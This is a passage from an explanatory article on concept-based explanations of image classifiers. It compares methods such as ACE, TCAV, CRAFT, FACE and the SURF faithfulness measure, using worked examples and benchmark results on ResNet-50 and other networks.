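| Bird species | 0.55 | 0.45 |

LF-CBM, one of the other methods, was given a list of concepts and used CLIP to detect them. LCBM had no list but matched the human labels at least as well on every dataset. The highest scores came from digits, where the labelled concepts are simple and unambiguous. Bird attributes are more like the parts and colours in a typical concept dictionary, and the average F1 on birds was 0.55, well below the 0.7 threshold in the example.

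The comparison did not include plain clustering, so it doesn't show whether LCBM would beat k-means. One-to-one matching also works best when the dictionary and the list of labels are about the same length. For CIFAR-100, the researchers had the models learn 20 concepts to match 20 broad categories. Someone exploring an unfamiliar set of images wouldn't know the right number in advance.

### Labelling the groups afterwards

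A fixed list can't give credit for a pattern that nobody thought to include. Researchers can instead ask an expert to judge the groups once they exist. Beattie and colleagues did this with *Heliconius* butterflies, in which subspecies of two different species have evolved almost identical wings. They trained autoencoders on 24,800 photographs and ranked the entries by how well each one separated two look-alikes:

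selectivity = 2 × |q − 0.5|

Here q is the probability that an entry responds more strongly to a random butterfly of one kind than to a random butterfly of the other. When q is 0.9, the selectivity is 0.8. An entry whose responses don't distinguish the two kinds has a selectivity of 0. The ranking requires each butterfly's subspecies but no labels for parts of the wing.

An expert on these wing patterns examined the five highest-ranked entries for each of three pairs. The top entry always matched a trait that biologists already use to tell the two apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing. In total, three to five of each pair's entries matched such a trait. Judging 15 entries takes far less work than outlining every wing. But the expert was one of the researchers, and the test can't show which known traits the autoencoder missed.

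A fixed list of labels can overlook much of what a language model has learned. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) used hierarchical clustering to divide the vectors of about 210,000 words in the last layer of BERT, a language model, into 1,000 clusters. They first compared the clusters with existing linguistic labels and counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same label, regardless of how many other words with that label were outside the cluster. Parts of speech matched the most clusters, at 30%, and merging them into nine broad categories raised this to 50%. Three people then examined 279 random clusters, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 87.1% of them meaningful. They needed 174 labels to describe what they found. For example, two neighbouring clusters both contained decimal numbers, but one had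 percentages and the other had sums of money, a difference that an existing label for numbers misses. The 87.1% may be too high, because people can often find some link between words and the study included no random groups for comparison. Annotation also took so much work that Dalvi and colleagues limited it to one layer. *ConceptX* (2022) reduces this work by automatically matching clusters to existing linguistic labels, so that people don't have to annotate those concepts again.

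## Testing whether the network uses the groups

A group can match a human label closely and still have no effect on the network's answer. Clustering uses everything a layer responds to, while the score for "zebra" may depend on only some of it. Suppose a layer has one unit for stripes and one for sky, and the network calculates

zebra score = 3 × stripes + 0 × sky

If many zebra photographs include sky, the clustering will return a group of sky pieces that people recognise at once, even though changing the amount of sky would not change the network's zebra score.

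Rebuilding the feature vectors accurately doesn't show that the groups capture what the network uses, because reconstruction error ignores how much each activation affects the class score. An error of 0.5 in the sky activation leaves the zebra score unchanged, while the same error in the stripes activation shifts it by 1.5, yet both add the same amount to the reconstruction error. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, replaced the activations with CRAFT's approximation and ran the rest of the network. For the class "train", only 40% of the images were still classified correctly. Their own method, also called FACE, adds a penalty to NMF for changing the predicted probabilities, and it kept accuracy at 100% for every class. This is partly by design, since the penalty targets what they measured.

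The two methods also gave different explanations of the same network. For "rabbit", CRAFT ranked the head first and FACE ranked the fur on the body first. Both groups make sense to people, so choosing between them requires a test on the network.

### The TCAV score

ACE ranks its groups with the test that Kim and colleagues call TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". The idea is to take the feature vector x of a class image, move it slightly along the concept's direction v, and see whether the class score rises. If h(x) is the class score that the rest of the network computes from x, the sensitivity is

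S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

The gradient ∇h(x) lists how fast the score rises with each activation, so S(x) is the rate at which it rises along v. The TCAV score is the share of class images for which this rate is positive:

TCAV = (class images with S(x) > 0) / (all class images)

If a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score for 45 of 50 zebra photographs, stripes have a TCAV score of 0.9.

A meaningless direction can also get a high score. In the last layer before the class scores, h(x) is a weighted sum w · x plus a constant, so the gradient is w for every image. S(x) is therefore also the same for every image, and the TCAV score is always 1 or 0 (unless v is perpendicular to w). A random direction has about an even chance of scoring 1. In earlier layers the gradient varies between images, but often not by much.

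Kim and colleagues fit each concept's direction about 500 times, each time with different random counterexamples. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", and the test removed it. However, with 500 runs even an average of 0.53 can pass, so passing doesn't show that a concept is important. The concept's own examples also stay the same in every run, so a quirk they share could produce a consistent result. For ACE, a useful control is to run the whole procedure on random segments of zebra photographs. If these score as high as the stripes group, the stripes direction may only separate zebra photographs from other photographs.

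The score also ignores the size of the effect. A concept that raises the class score by a tiny amount in all 50 images gets 1.0, while one that raises it a lot in 40 of them gets 0.8. In the last layer, a researcher can avoid this by calculating the concept's contribution directly, as the amount of the concept in an image multiplied by w · v. Fel and colleagues proved that in that layer, several importance measures that take size into account achieve the best possible results on three standard faithfulness tests.

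Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks where they had a good idea of whether the network used the picture or a caption. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, replaced a different share of the captions with random words in each of four training sets, and trained a network on each set. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, which cue a network used depended on how reliable its training captions had been. TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two very different cues, but separating two overlapping groups from the same photographs is harder.

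### Adding, removing and pasting ACE's concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's rankings on Inception-V3 with 1,000 validation images from the 100 classes they had studied. They cut each image into segments, assigned each segment to the most similar concept, and then added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores. They report that accuracy reached roughly 80% of its original level with only the top five concepts visible. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right.

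Another experiment tested whether the arrangement of the parts matters. For each class, the researchers made 100 images by pasting examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. For example, it classified images of scattered pieces of zebra skin as "zebra". Random guessing among the 1,000 possible classes would be correct 0.1% of the time.

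The pasting test shows that the network can recognize at least some classes from these pieces without the shape of the whole object. It doesn't show that TCAV had picked out the right four concepts, because Ghorbani and colleagues did not paste the least important concepts for comparison. Perhaps the network would recognize a zebra from almost any four pieces of one. The network may also rely more on shape when it is visible in a photograph.

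A later test by Grobrügge and colleagues was less favourable to ACE. They added and removed concepts in 500 images from ten classes, using a ResNet-50. HU-MCD did best overall, and ACE was close to random when they added concepts to a fully masked image. ACE had one disadvantage in that its TCAV scores rank concepts for a whole class, whereas HU-MCD ranks them for each image. The researchers also hid regions the way each method originally did, so the results depend on the hiding method as well as the concepts.

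### What the basketball jerseys show

ACE ranked jerseys above the ball for "basketball", and Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. A pattern that common will probably form a group whichever network produces the feature vectors, so the existence of a jersey group is little evidence about Inception-V3. The ranking and the pasting test are stronger evidence, because moving a basketball image's feature vector towards "jersey" tended to raise the class score, and the network classified some images with pasted jerseys as basketball.

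Together, the two findings suggest that the network learned to use jerseys because they were a reliable clue in training. But "ranked above the ball" means only that the score rose for a larger share of images, so the ball could still contribute more to the score in each image. Ghorbani and colleagues also don't report how many of the 50 images showed a ball, or how often jerseys appear in other classes. Jerseys would be a much weaker clue if they were also common in photographs of volleyball and rugby.

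Photographs that separate the two clues would give a clearer answer. A researcher could collect pictures of basketballs without players and of players in jerseys without a ball, then compare the scores for "basketball". The original sample is unsuitable for this comparison because only two of its images lack a jersey.

### The objection to deletion tests

If a network stops predicting "zebra" when the stripes in a photograph are greyed out, the cause may be the grey patch, which is an unusual input, rather than the missing stripes. Blacking out squares of an image was enough to make Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 predict mazes and crossword puzzles. The patch may also preserve the animal's outline, so some evidence for "zebra" remains.

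Kumar and Ahuja argue that the problem is just as serious inside the network. CRAFT's test, for example, sets the amount of a concept to zero and rebuilds the feature vector. Suppose "stripes" is (1, 0) and "fur" is (0.6, 0.8), so a patch with an amount of 1 for each is (1.6, 0.8). Deleting "stripes" leaves (0.6, 0.8), which still has an activation of 0.6 in the stripes unit. The rebuilt vector may also be one that no real photograph produces, and a network's behaviour on such vectors may be weak evidence of its behaviour on photographs. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers hid a model's reliance on a feature it should not have used by changing its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs.

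Their conclusion that deletion tests are too unreliable to use seems a little too strong. If the holes left by deletion were the only cause of the errors, removing five random concepts would cause as many errors as removing the top five. Ghorbani and colleagues plotted random and reversed orders for comparison, but the comparison is fair only if the holes cover similar areas. Removing a group that covers most of the animal will cause more errors than removing one that covers a few blades of grass, whatever their importance scores.

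### Predicting every class score

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), leaves the image alone. It checks whether the concepts and their importance scores are enough to predict what the network outputs. For each class i, SURF calculates

predicted scoreᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ sᵢₖ

where sᵢₖ is the strength of that class's concept k in the image and αᵢₖ is its importance. Kumar and Ahuja chose a plain weighted sum because it is close to what a reader does with an explanation, such as "strong stripes, and stripes matter a lot, so probably a zebra". A more complicated formula might predict the scores better, but the reader would then have to understand the formula as well.

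SURF compares the predicted and true outputs in two ways. The first is the average absolute difference between the class scores. For the second, it converts both sets of scores into probabilities and calculates

probability error = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

where pᵢ is the network's probability for class i and p̂ᵢ is the predicted one. The error is 0 if they match exactly and 1 if they put all their probability on different classes.

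Checking only whether the explanation gives the same top class as the network can miss errors in the probabilities. Suppose the network gives zebra, horse and llama probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the explanation gives 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Zebra is the top class in both, but the probabilities differ by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.35, so the probability error is 0.70 / 2 = 0.35. A reader of this explanation would think that llama was a close second, when the network gave it a probability of only 0.05.

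To test SURF itself, Kumar and Ahuja needed explanations whose quality they knew in advance. A perfect explanation is easy to construct for the final layer, because each class score is a weighted sum. They used each class's weight vector as its only concept and the vector's length as the importance. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts too. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 they had retrained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. It also includes two older measures, one from ICE and one from ConceptSHAP, which searches for concepts from which the network's predictions can be recovered.

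| Explanation | Same top class (SURF) | Probability error, SURF | Probability error, ICE's measure | Probability error, ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Same concepts, random importances | 97.5% | 0.862 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Random concepts and importances | 1.3% | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure rebuilds the feature vector without using the importances, so it does not detect the first stage of randomisation. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network to turn concept strengths back into feature vectors, and it gave random concepts a better score than the real weights. Only SURF's score got worse at each stage. In the middle row, the top class agreed 97.5% of the time despite an error of 0.862, so agreement on the top class can be misleading.

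Passing this check is a minimum requirement. The perfect explanation is also useless to a reader, because it describes a class by 2,048 weights that may not correspond to anything recognisable. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF alongside a test of whether people understand the concepts.

### The ResNet-50 benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. The seventh method, CDISCO, finds concepts with a technique closely related to PCA. "Rank correlation" measures how well the predicted order of all 101 classes matches the true order. A perfect match scores 1 and a random order scores about 0.

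| Method | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. CRAFT usually picked the right top class, but its error was almost the same as that of completely random concepts.

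Part of CRAFT's error may come from the scale of its importance scores. SURF multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds the results, but neither CRAFT's nor ICE's scores were designed as weights in a sum. CRAFT's measure how much each concept affects the variation in the output, and ICE's are TCAV scores. If a concept's true weight is 4 and its TCAV score is 1, SURF predicts a quarter of its contribution. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the network's final weights, which fit the formula exactly. Multiplying all of a method's scores by one constant before the comparison would be fairer. It would not fully correct the results for CRAFT or ICE, because their rank correlations were below 0.1 and such a constant leaves the order of the classes unchanged.

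The sparse autoencoder's lead also depends on the network and the task. Its probability error was 0.226 on Inception-V3 but 0.567 on VGG-11. On VGG-11, it picked the right top class only 62.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ICE. On facial attribute prediction, MCD matched 96.6% of the network's answers, while the autoencoder matched 81.9%.

ACE and plain k-means are not among the seven methods, so the benchmark doesn't show how faithful clustering is. Someone could apply the same idea to k-means without much difficulty. ResNet-50 averages the feature vectors from its last grid and then takes a weighted sum for each class. Replacing each vector with its nearest cluster centre therefore gives a simple prediction based on how much of the image each cluster covers. Suppose the zebra weights give the stripes centre a score of 12 and the grass centre a score of 1. If 20 of the 49 grid positions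 show stripes and 29 show grass, the predicted zebra score is

(20 × 12 + 29 × 1) / 49 ≈ 5.5

Results from Fel and colleagues suggest that k-means may avoid one fault of deletion. On EfficientNetV2, cluster centres lay closer to real feature vectors than the approximations from NMF or PCA did, and on two other networks k-means tied with NMF. But a centre ignores all differences within its cluster, which the network may use.

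### Why concepts from one class fail on others

Kumar and Ahuja offer two explanations for the poor results. The first is that every method except ConceptSHAP and the sparse autoencoder finds concepts separately for each class, using only that class's images. Predicting all the probabilities for one zebra photograph with SURF also requires a score for "car", calculated from concepts found only in photographs of cars.

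Suppose the true car score is 2 × wheels − 3 × stripes. Car photographs contain almost no stripes, so a dictionary built from them has an entry for wheels and none for stripes. It predicts 2 × wheels, which is correct for cars. But for a zebra photograph with no wheels and a stripes activation of 2, the dictionary predicts 0, while the true score is −6. The dictionary leaves out features that lower the car score because they rarely appear in car photographs.

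A dictionary of concepts built from one class's images can show what raises the zebra score among zebras, but not why the network preferred "zebra" to "horse". This limitation matters most when the network makes mistakes. If it classifies distant zebras as llamas, the zebra dictionary may show that the stripes are weak, but not what raised the llama score. One remedy is to cluster images from several easily confused classes together and measure how each group affects the scores for all those classes.

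ConceptSHAP also shares concepts between classes but did almost no better than random, so sharing alone is not enough. It may have done badly because Kumar and Ahuja limited it to 100 concepts in total to save computation, while the autoencoder had 505. The second reason they give is that most methods don't require the concepts' contributions to add up to the class score. MCD, HU-MCD and ICE do, but only by including a leftover part that has no interpretation and can't appear in the explanation.

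FACE addresses the second problem more than the first. Its penalty term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities the network produces from the original activations and from the approximated ones. A small penalty guarantees a small error in the probabilities. If the penalty is 0.02 for an image, the error is at most √(0.02 / 2) = 0.1. But if FACE learns its concepts from one class's images, as these methods typically do, the guarantee doesn't extend to photographs of other classes.

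SURF also works only for the final layer, where the class scores are a weighted sum of the activations. ACE takes its feature vectors from an earlier layer of Inception-V3, and no fixed weighted sum can reproduce how the later layers combine activations. SURF therefore can't score ACE in its published form, and Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers to future work. TCAV can test concepts in earlier layers because it only needs the gradient, but it doesn't check whether the concepts are enough to predict the output.

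### More concepts don't always help

When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts per class, which should let the concepts explain more of the output, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily on SURF's two errors, and their gains soon levelled off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the errors.

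HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD when both had few concepts, but less faithful when they had more. Grobrügge and colleagues had found HU-MCD at least as faithful as MCD in their deletion and insertion tests, so the choice of test can change which method looks better.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the number of concepts at the point where the error stops falling, instead of a fixed default such as ACE's 25. For k-means, this means rerunning the clustering with several values of K and measuring the error each time on new images, including some from other classes. If the error stays high however large K gets, the cause is probably the choice of images or layer, and adding more clusters will only make the dictionary harder to read.
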